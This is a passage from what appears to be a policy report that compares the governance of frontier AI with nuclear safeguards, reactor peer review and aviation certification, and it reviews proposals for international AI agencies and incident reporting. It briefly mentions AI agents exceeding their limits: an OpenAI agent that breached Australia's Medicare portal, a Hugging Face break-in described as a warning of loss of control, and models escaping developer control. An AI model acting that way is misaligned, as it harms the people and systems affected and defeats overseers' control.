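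Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they take samples. Suppose a store holds 100 identical items, and a state would have to replace 10 of them with dummies to steal a significant quantity. An inspector who tests 20 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy. If two items were enough for a bomb, the chance would be only 36%. The chance of detection therefore depends on the official significant quantities, which critics think are too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight.

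Plants that process plutonium in bulk are harder to check. If a plant handled 8,000 kg a year and measured it to within 1%, its records could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if none had been stolen.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Accounting for declared material does not reveal material that a state never declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted regular inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had a large secret weapons programme. Some of the work took place in buildings next to those the IAEA was inspecting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*. The review attributes the failure mainly to the safeguards system itself, which concentrated on whether declared material stayed where it belonged.

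Member states and the IAEA spent five years reconsidering the system, as *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* recounts, and agreed on the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that adopt it must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. They must also let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take surface samples, which can reveal tiny traces of nuclear material.

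The protocol is voluntary and is in force in about 140 states. Accepting it is a costly signal in Kydd's sense, because a state with a secret plant risks exposure, while an honest one mostly gives up some privacy. Refusal is weaker evidence of bad intentions, because a state can have other reasons to refuse. Brazil has long objected to accepting more inspections while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. A state can also stop applying the protocol after signing it, as Iran did in 2006, having signed in December 2003.

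North Korea showed that detecting a violation may not be enough to stop it. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that the country's first declaration of plutonium did not match their measurements. The IAEA asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it cannot force a state to comply.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

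Arms control between rivals requires the strongest states to give something up. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* counts 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missile systems destroyed. The treaty covered both conventional and nuclear missiles, so inspectors did not have to work out which kind of warhead a missile carried.

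Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. American inspectors then had 60 days to visit 133 Soviet facilities and check the list, according to an American inspection official in the National Academies' *Challenges for the 1990s*. Inspectors also watched the other side destroy its missiles, confirmed that bases had closed, and made visits at short notice. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States sent 129 teams just to observe the Soviet eliminations. Up to 30 inspectors from each side lived outside a missile plant in the other country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked vehicles leaving the plant.

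At the signing of the INF Treaty, Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". The proverb leaves open whether verification replaces trust or helps create it. The American agency responsible for the inspections believed it created trust. In a statement quoted in The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, the agency credited "growing trust" for the two countries' later work on dismantling weapons.

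This claim has some merit, since each government had let foreign officers into some of its most secret factories. But the agency was judging its own programme, and the Cold War was ending at the same time. Compliance under strict inspection is also weak evidence of a state's intentions, like the signature in the earlier example, because a state that would otherwise cheat will comply if it expects to be caught. Agreeing to the inspections was probably better evidence of Soviet intentions than passing them.

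### How the arms treaties ended

The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed its missile and said the range was 480 km, just under the limit, but observers could not confirm the range from the missile's exterior. The United States left the treaty that August.

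Verification only partly succeeded here. The on-site inspections had ended years before the dispute, and the inspectors at Votkinsk might have missed the missile anyway, because another organisation had developed it. American intelligence did detect the tests, but the two governments had no neutral body to rule on the evidence and no agreed check that would settle the question. The United States had another reason to leave the treaty, because China was building missiles of this kind and had never joined.

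New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2022 Russia refused to resume them, and in 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. American officials said they could no longer fully verify Russian numbers, but they did not accuse Russia of large violations of the limits.

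New START expired on 5 February 2026. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits temporarily, but the United States did not take up the offer because it did not want to restrict its arsenal while China's was growing. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

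On the day of their meeting about AI in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met Putin to discuss nuclear weapons. The three agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Rotativo's *Una guerra nuclear no puede ganarse, firman China, EU y Rusia* (2026) notes that their declaration set no dates or procedures for it. China wants the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals first. Those two countries have more than 5,000 warheads each, while China has just over 600, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

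New START's inspections failed because political support for the treaty had already failed. The INF case is more mixed, but better inspections would probably not have saved a treaty that both governments had come to see as a disadvantage. The rise of a country outside both treaties also weakened them. The same could happen to an AI agreement between the United States and China if companies in a third country caught up.

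### The Iran agreement

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a clearer test, because inspections were working well when it broke down. Iran accepted limits in return for relief from sanctions. It could keep at most 300 kg of 3.67% enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges. That amount contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium.

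The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with the main limits. In 2016 Iran twice slightly exceeded its limit for heavy water, which some reactors use, and corrected this by sending the excess abroad. In May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored the sanctions. His main objections were that the agreement's limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

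Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month. Brundage points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that this happened even though hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions about Iran.

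Three years of compliance under close inspection showed little about what Iran would do once the limits expired, as defenders of the withdrawal can point out, but that doesn't show that the United States was safer without the limits. Inspections let Washington check what Iran was doing, while Iran had to rely on trust about what the next American president would do. Any government negotiating with Washington over AI will remember this. The agreement was easier to leave because it was not a ratified treaty, but the United States also left the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

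### Reactor safety after Chernobyl

On 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear power plant detected radiation from Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government confirmed the accident only that evening. By the end of September, governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others immediately of a nuclear accident that could affect them. Australia had no comparable right to a warning when an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal.

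Nuclear operators from East and West also organised themselves, founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989. WANO sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to observe how a plant works for two or three weeks, then give their criticisms to the operator in confidence. It also circulates reports of accidents and near misses so operators can learn from each other's mistakes.

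The Convention on Nuclear Safety came into force in 1996. Each member writes a report on the safety of its civilian power plants, other members send questions, and they all meet every three years to discuss the answers. The convention does not provide for inspections or penalties.

Peer review among nuclear operators requires less trust than arms control because no operator gains when another has an accident. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, Germany shut eight reactors that had nothing to do with it. Operators must still trust each other with embarrassing information, so the reviews are confidential. As a result, the public cannot tell which plants did badly.

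The best evidence that peer review changes conduct comes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American body that plant operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). In 1987 regulators shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the operating company's board a severe assessment of its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. The institute had this influence because company heads learned how their plants compared with others, poor ratings could raise insurance costs, and a government regulator could close a plant.

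Unplanned reactor shutdowns, a common sign of poor operation, became much rarer in the United States during the 1980s and in many other countries during the 1990s. Peer review may have contributed, but equipment and regulation also improved. Nearly every operator had joined WANO, so researchers have no good comparison group.

Fukushima is evidence that international oversight of nuclear safety was too weak. Japan belonged to WANO and the convention, and an IAEA team had reviewed its regulators in 2007. The team recommended clarifying their roles and suggested that the law state the main regulator's independence more clearly. Japan created a properly independent regulator only in 2012, after the disaster. WANO responded to Fukushima by making its reviews more frequent, which suggests that its members also thought the old system was too weak.

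Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria closed their older Soviet-designed reactors largely because the European Union made this a condition of membership. Ukraine closed the last reactor at Chernobyl in 2000 after Western governments promised money. Peer review seems to improve daily practice in plants whose operators already want to run them well, especially when poor performers have something to lose, but it has done less to make governments accept large costs.

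Rivals may find it harder to share safety technology than to criticise each other's practice. Jeffrey Ding studied American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary, Ding found that more complex technologies required more trust between the two sides, because explaining them meant working closely together and risking the exposure of secrets.

### How well the analogy fits AI

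Unlike bomb material, AI capability is neither scarce nor measurable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an AI agency without an equivalent to bomb material would copy the IAEA's form but not the knowledge it depends on. The usual answer is to count advanced chips. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that controlled nuclear goods each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three.

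This is a strong argument for controlling chips, but chips are a less stable measure than uranium. A given bomb takes as much uranium-235 to make today as it did in 1987. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ in four years, well below the European and Californian thresholds. An agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting more developers.

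The number of facilities is more encouraging. Belfield thinks governments could concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest companies, because training a frontier model takes huge and expensive data centres. But a thief can copy a trained model, which is impossible with plutonium, and run it on far fewer chips than training it required.

Governments ran the first nuclear programmes and still control all nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. Governing AI is therefore more like reactor safety, where private companies run many of the plants and governments regulate them, than arms control, where governments promise to restrain their own forces.

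The incidents of 2026 have partly weakened the point, often made by critics, that AI has had no Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the UN's scientific panel called the Hugging Face break-in "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control. But the break-in killed nobody, and people can still dispute what it means. Even a catastrophe may not produce agreement. A year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and the two countries began an arms race. Chernobyl quickly led to a treaty, but that treaty dealt with warnings and required little sacrifice.

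The hardest difference to overcome is that civilian and military uses are more difficult to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bombs typically use about 90%, so inspectors can check the enrichment level. This boundary is imperfect because the same centrifuges can produce both, but AI may have no boundary at all. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software so that engineers can repair them can also find them for an attacker. The INF Treaty avoided this kind of problem by banning missiles regardless of their warheads, but governments could do without those missiles. They would not give up general-purpose AI, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives AI's general usefulness as the main reason the nuclear model fails.

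### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, suggested an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Later proposals are more detailed, and most borrow from non-proliferation.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research, share benefits and monitor whether governments regulate frontier AI properly. It would grow out of existing cooperation between national AI safety institutes and eventually take part in data centre audits. A Secure Chips Agreement would support it by allowing only countries with certified regulation to import the most advanced chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also starts from the NPT and IAEA, and adds the treaty banning chemical weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal for a UN-convened agency that would begin with talks between the United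 States and China and exist in some form by 2028.

That would be quick. A historian of the IAEA notes in Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* that governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the agency. Other critics doubt that such an agency could do its job. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026) that an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. Akash Wasil argues in Lawfare that advocates need to account for the trouble that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have had in Iran, Syria and Russia. Brundage accepts the lesson of Iran but still supports the idea, and thinks the comparison between nuclear material and computing power is better than many people believe.

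A more basic difficulty is that the NPT places the fewest demands on the states that matter most for AI. The five nuclear powers accept safeguards only voluntarily, on civilian material they choose, and the IAEA's glossary allows for the possibility that they will withdraw that material without telling the agency. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would require inspections everywhere except the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models. It could still keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to other countries, but it would do nothing to slow a race between the two.

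Belfield's version avoids the exemption, since in principle it would certify every country. But the incentive is weaker for China, which is developing its own chips and has seen Washington tighten export controls without offering to restore access in exchange for inspections. The Soviet Union thought the Baruch Plan would preserve American nuclear dominance. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it makes one country's lead permanent. Beijing has good reason to think a chip agreement led by Washington would do that.

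Restraint between the two leaders would have to come from something closer to arms control. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) calls for an outright ban. Like the INF Treaty, it would prohibit a whole category, which is simpler than limiting it. But INF inspectors started with a list of missiles they could count. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so governments would have to agree on which kinds of research lead to it and let each other inspect for that research.

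Reactor safety has attracted less attention as a model, though some recent proposals resemble it. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that, at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Germany and Singapore called for mandatory testing and incident reporting. Austria has offered to host a UN body in Vienna, where the IAEA is based. Life.ru's *Канцлер Австрии призвал установить международный контроль над ИИ* describes this body as a centre for drafting common rules and does not mention inspections.

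Rivals could begin incident reporting and peer review immediately, because neither requires them to agree about who should lead in AI. AI companies have a weaker common interest than reactor operators, since an accident at one company may send customers to its competitors, even if it also brings regulation on them all. They also have more secrets to protect from each other. A review team from a rival laboratory could learn valuable ones in two weeks, so reviewers would probably have to come from independent organisations or government institutes. American reactor operators listened to their reviewers partly because insurers and a regulator backed the reviewers. The American and Chinese governments would each have to give AI companies a similar reason to listen.

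## What aviation governance shows

Airline passengers depend on foreign regulators every day. When an Ethiopian airliner lands in London, British officials accept Ethiopia's certificates instead of testing the pilots or inspecting the plane's design themselves. Ethiopia in turn relied on the American or European regulator that approved the design. Under this arrangement, called mutual recognition, a state accepts another's certificate without repeating its checks. This takes more trust than the reactor reviews described above, because here one country's regulator stands in for another's.

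### How aircraft cross borders

The legal basis is the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), better known as the Chicago Convention. It gives every state complete sovereignty over its airspace, and a foreign airline needs permission to run a scheduled service there, so no state is obliged to open a route. The convention addresses the risk that each country might otherwise insist on certifying every visiting aircraft and pilot itself.

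The convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. The system works in four steps:

1. ICAO adopts minimum standards on matters such as airworthiness, pilot licensing and accident investigation (Article 37).
2. A state that cannot or will not follow a standard must immediately tell ICAO how its own practice differs, and ICAO informs all the other members (Article 38).
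3. The state that registers an aircraft certifies it as airworthy and licenses its crew (Articles 31 and 32).
4. Other members must recognise those certificates and licences if the requirements behind them meet the minimum standards (Article 33).

Article 38 lets a government openly depart from a standard. But if an aircraft or pilot falls short of a standard, the certificate must list the shortcomings, and the aircraft or pilot may fly abroad only with permission from each state they enter. AI principles have no equivalent. A public list of differences could prevent the kind of misunderstanding over "human control" described earlier.

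ICAO has modest powers. Its governing council can report a breach to the other members, but it cannot ground an aircraft. The convention does not cover military, customs or police aircraft, so rivals could join it without opening their air forces to outsiders.

### Audits and access to markets

Under Article 33, governments need to know whether a foreign regulator's requirements meet the minimum and whether its officials apply them. ICAO has audited its members since 1999 to help governments find out. The law firm Deneys explains that auditors use standard questions in eight areas, including legislation, airworthiness and accident investigation. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which the auditors find its practice satisfactory.

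The world average score reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. The weakest areas were fixing known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out continuous inspections. Scores can rise quickly, as Nigeria's did from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, according to LogistAfrica's *Nigeria*.

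Audits are infrequent, however. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) records 20 audit activities in 2025 and seven postponements. At that rate, the average member would receive a visit about once a decade. Auditors identified 2,862 shortcomings that year, and states resolved 985, some of which may date from earlier audits. A good score from ten years ago is weak evidence if the regulator has since lost half its inspectors. An ICAO official quoted in the newsletter sees a clear need to consider time limits for old results.

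Some governments also make their own checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign regulators since 1992, placing those that meet ICAO standards in category 1 and the rest in category 2. Airlines from a category 2 country cannot start or expand services to the United States. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its category 1 rating in September 2023, after Mexico changed its aviation law. In the meantime, American airlines could still add flights between the two countries. Thailand spent more than nine years in category 2, so the penalty does not always bring quick reform.

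Aviation governance can also punish honesty. In June 2020 Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 pilots might have had someone else sit their exams. Within weeks the European Union suspended Pakistan International Airlines and the FAA downgraded Pakistan's safety rating, although the authorities later cleared many of the pilots. The suspension was reasonable, since foreign regulators could no longer rely on Pakistani licences. But another government with the same problem might decide to keep quiet.

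It is harder to show that audits and ratings prevent crashes. Countries with higher scores tend to have fewer accidents, but they also tend to be richer and to have newer aircraft. The evidence from finance is better. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, lists countries with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were more likely to adopt the laws FATF wanted, partly because banks treated them as risky. This supports the idea that markets can enforce a standard, though a government may pass a law to get off the list and then fail to enforce it.

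### Investigating accidents without blame

When a foreign aircraft crashes, Article 26 of the Chicago Convention requires the state where it happened to hold an inquiry. The state that registered the aircraft may send observers and must receive the findings. ICAO set out the procedure in Annex 13, first adopted in 1951. The states of the aircraft's designer, manufacturer and operator can now take part too. Investigators should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if possible.

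Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and it should not assign blame or liability. A mechanic who fitted a part wrongly is more likely to admit it if the admission will not be used in a prosecution, and other airlines can then check the same part. The United States applies the same idea to mistakes that caused no accident. Pilots can report them confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally imposes no penalty. Annex 13 does not stop the police from running a separate inquiry, so its protection is incomplete.

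Many investigations fall short of the rules. UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities* cites a finding by IATA, the airlines' association, that investigators completed only 63% of reports on time for accidents between 2019 and 2023, and only 19% in Africa. Lack of money and staff probably explains much of this, but some governments have had something to hide. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran denied shooting it down for three days and did not send the flight recorders abroad for analysis until July. China had not published a final report three years after a China Eastern crash killed 132 people in March 2022.

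Investigators can also disagree without hiding evidence. After an EgyptAir flight crashed off the American coast in 1999, American investigators attributed the crash to the co-pilot's actions, while Egypt blamed a mechanical fault. Annex 13 lets participating states attach their objections to the final report, so outsiders can compare the two accounts. No such procedure existed for the 2026 violations involving AI agents. An AI version of Article 26 would have put Australia in charge of investigating the Medicare breach, with American officials present and OpenAI's engineers available to explain the agent.

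### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases, flight control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA had approved the design, and regulators elsewhere had accepted its judgement with limited checks of their own. Article 33 itself covers the certificates of individual aircraft. Acceptance of a design rests mostly on agreements between regulators, which apply the same principle.

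China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March. The FAA told other regulators that day that the aircraft was airworthy, and on 12 March it said it had no basis for grounding it. The European Union, Singapore and many others grounded it anyway. Canada followed on 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested the two flights had behaved alike. The United States grounded the aircraft a few hours later.

| Regulator | Stopped flights | Allowed them again |
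|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| Singapore | 12 March 2019 | September 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

Even a regulator that had trusted the FAA completely could have grounded the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, so the groundings do not necessarily show a sudden loss of faith in the FAA. Suppose a regulator was 99% sure that the MAX was as safe as other airliners, which have about 0.2 fatal crashes per million flights, and saw a 1% chance of a fault that would raise the rate to 4 per million. The MAX had made roughly half a million flights. The probability of two or more fatal crashes in that many flights would be about 0.5% for a safe aircraft and 59% for a faulty one. By Bayes' rule, the regulator's confidence in the aircraft should fall from 99%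 to about 44%. If the fault would only have raised the rate to 2 per million, confidence would still fall to 64%, which is far too low for an airliner.

Later events are better evidence that the FAA had lost its reputation. In October 2019 a panel that included experts from nine foreign regulators reported that the FAA had not fully understood the new software. Boeing had given the FAA incomplete information, and the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. European officials said they would review the corrected design themselves. They made their own test flights and examined parts of the flight controls that the FAA had not reopened. Canada and the EU also allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning, but the FAA did not.

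The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after battery failures, and other regulators followed within about a day. When the FAA approved a repair in April, Japan accepted it within days. With the 737 MAX, the EU took two months after the FAA's approval and China took more than a year. Nobody had died on a 787, though, and poor relations with Washington may explain part of China's delay. Still, foreign regulators' opinion of the FAA's work changed a great deal between 2013 and 2020, under nearly the same legal agreements.

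Investigators had a similar problem. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France rather than the United States, whose regulator and manufacturer were under scrutiny. After Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, American investigators agreed that the software was at fault but complained that the report left out their comments about the crew.

Governments depend on AI companies in the same way that the FAA depends on Boeing. Foreign officials would put little trust in a government's certificate for a frontier model unless they could see how much of the checking that government had done itself.

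### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose to do for AI what ICAO and the FAA's ratings do for aviation. An International AI Organization would certify countries, and certified countries would trade AI only with each other. Their plan leaves out military and intelligence systems, much as the Chicago Convention leaves out air forces. It would work as follows:

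1. Governments with advanced AI industries set up regulators, help other countries do the same, and agree on minimum standards.
2. Each government licenses the most powerful models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest, as examples, thresholds of 10²⁴ operations for a model and 1,000 specialised chips for a data centre.
3. The new organisation audits each country's laws and checks whether its regulator can enforce them. It does not normally inspect companies.
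4. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to those countries.
5. After some notice, a country must have these bans in its own law to keep its certificate.

Punishing a violator is expensive, so each government would prefer to leave it to others. The last step is meant to solve this problem by putting the bans in national law in advance, so that they take effect unless governments act to stop them. Trager and colleagues admit that if a large market left, others might repeal their bans in turn, and the arrangement could collapse.

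Trager and colleagues also address governments' possible fear that inspectors will steal their companies' secrets. They propose that national regulators deal with companies and pass on only the information needed for the audit. This does not fully solve the problem, because writing a good standard may require secret knowledge. For example, a threshold based on computation should fall when someone invents a more efficient training method. The organisation could receive such information in confidential briefings, as the IAEA does with national intelligence, or accept a recommended threshold without hearing the reasons. Trager and colleagues expect that some countries would still refuse to share.

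Small countries may be unable to afford a competent AI regulator. The organisation would offer to monitor their companies and leave penalties to the national government. To keep powerful countries interested, it could reserve board seats for those with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. But Trager and colleagues concede that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than they did over aviation, so they leave open whether the organisation should belong to the UN. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that it could start with just a few major players.

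The paper's evidence is encouraging but limited. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew enormously, but better engines, radar and navigation also contributed. The paper also reports that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. That figure mainly measures whether countries have passed the required laws, and the FATF itself found that many still struggled to apply them. A 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that treaties on trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This doesn't quite show that adding a trade penalty to a safety treaty makes it work better.

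### What became of the proposal

Governments have not created the organisation, and the first step is far from complete. Trager and colleagues expected countries with advanced AI to introduce licensing, or something close to it. China requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public. The EU and California instead require developers of the most powerful models to assess risks and report serious incidents. The United States, the country that matters most, has no national licence for frontier AI, so an international auditor would have little to audit there.

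Later writers have kept parts of the idea. Belfield's plan, described above, keeps certification of countries and controls on chips but drops the ban on products made with uncertified AI. His version is easier to enforce because customs officers can find a chip more easily than they can tell which model helped to design a car. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that cites the proposal, recommends a treaty that would apply above a threshold of computing power. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could order a pause in development. This reaches further into companies than certifying countries does, so governments would have to give up more control.

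The EU already uses access to its market in a simpler way, by requiring any company that wants to sell a general-purpose model there to follow the AI Act, wherever the company is based. This doesn't depend on foreign regulators' cooperation, but it gives the EU no assurance about models that companies train abroad and use only internally. The agent that entered the Medicare portal, for example, was running in an internal test.

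### Proposals for shared incident reporting

Governments have made more progress on reporting accidents, though mostly within their own borders. In February 2025 the OECD proposed a common 29-item form for reporting AI incidents, so that countries could compare and combine their records. A European code of practice published that July calls for developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. California's 2025 law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

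None of these would clearly have helped Australia. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach 30 days after discovering it, but the breach probably fell outside California's definition, which mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Even if it had qualified, the report would have gone to officials in Sacramento. The main thing missing is a duty to warn the country where the harm occurs. The 1986 nuclear convention imposes such a duty, and the planned US-China channel would provide one for two countries.

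In May 2026, scientists meeting in Singapore listed shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents as a research priority. In September, Germany and Singapore proposed at the UN that reporting be mandatory. Neither settles whether companies should be protected from punishment for what they report, a question Annex 13 answers for accident investigators. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, who compared reporting systems in nine industries in 2025, treat this kind of choice as part of a larger one about what the reports are for. A regulator that wants to enforce a law needs to know who broke it, while one that wants to learn from incidents may get more reports if it promises confidentiality.

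The answer for AI may be to give two tasks to separate bodies, as aviation does. One body would collect reports of mistakes and near misses in confidence, and the other would punish companies that hid serious harm. Reporting would be harder for AI companies than for pilots, because a report might describe a weakness that attackers or competitors could use.

Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong, while *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry of plans for future emergencies. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans that set out what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Those with good plans might get government contracts or access to public computers. They might also have to post a bond,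 which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

The bond would put money behind statements that otherwise cost little to make, bringing them closer to costly signals. The registry might also help with trust. Mengesha cites experiments in which people who did not know how close a shared disaster was stopped contributing to prevent it, because each expected the others to hold back. Published plans could reduce that doubt, but Mengesha designed the registry for a single authority, and rival governments would probably keep their most important plans secret.

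### Where the analogy fails

Aviation regulators know what a safe aircraft is. They can measure how much load a wing will bear, and they have learned from decades of crashes what usually goes wrong. AI developers cannot yet reliably predict what a new model will do, and tests may miss abilities that appear later. AI also changes faster than aviation. Under the Chicago Convention, a new airworthiness standard does not apply to designs submitted within three years of its adoption, a period that covers several generations of AI models.

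Aviation also has an agreed measure of safety. ICAO counted 2.2 accidents per million departures in 2025, down from 2.6 the year before, with four fatal accidents in about 38 million flights. Even with this many flights, the figures are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people. For AI, the risk of rare disasters is much harder to estimate. If developers released 100 frontier models without a catastrophe, that record would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk above about 3% per release, and airline passengers would not accept a 3% risk of a crash on each flight.

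Counting smaller incidents would give more data, but governments first have to agree on what to count. Mengesha points out that nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks fit standard categories better than AI harms do. It is not obvious how to classify a model that partly escapes its developer's control, or one that gradually harms the mental health of vulnerable users. Mengesha adds that waiting to learn these lessons from accidents, as other industries did, may be unacceptable if the accidents are severe.

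Recognising a foreign certificate is also riskier when one failure can affect everyone. If a country relies on 20 foreign regulators, and each has a 1% chance per year of approving something dangerous, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 18%. In aviation, the result might be a crash, after which regulators can ground the rest of the fleet. But if a regulator wrongly approved an AI model and its developer then published it for anyone to download, nobody could recall all the copies.

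The commercial incentive may be the hardest part of aviation governance to reproduce for AI. An airline earns nothing from a route if the country at the other end refuses to let it land, so it wants its own regulator to keep a good rating. An AI company can serve foreign customers over the internet, so its home government may be under little pressure to join an international agreement. If the United States stayed out, Australia could enforce the rules only by banning products made with American AI, and the ban would probably hurt Australian companies more than American ones. Market access is a valuable reward only when members have something the outsider cannot easily do without.

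Governments could still borrow from aviation without a trade ban. They could tell each other where their rules for frontier AI differ, warn a country when an AI system causes harm there, and let that country investigate with help from the country where the developer is based. These steps would not make an American or Chinese certificate for a frontier model believable abroad, because foreign officials would still need a way to check the claims behind it.

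## Checking promises about AI

Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or records, whether a state does what it promised. In principle it could make trust unnecessary, because a government that could see every violation immediately and respond before the violator gained anything would not need its rival to be honest. Coe and Vaynman (2019) make this point about weapons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, then ask why states have so seldom acted on it.

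Real checks miss some cheating, so states still need some trust in each other. In the assurance game used earlier, a state restrains itself if it sees more than a 2/3 chance that its rival will too. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival would keep its word without checks. If checks would deter a rival that would otherwise cheat with probability d, the chance of restraint rises to 0.4 + 0.6d, which is more than 2/3 when d is above about 0.44. If the state put the chance that the rival would keep its word without checks at only 10%, d would have to be above about 0.63. Governments that trust each other less therefore need better checks, but rivals are the least likely to allow them.

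### What would count as evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper without formal peer review, divides verification into four questions. Did the developer do the computing it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did its known data centres do anything else? Does it have undeclared chips or data centres?

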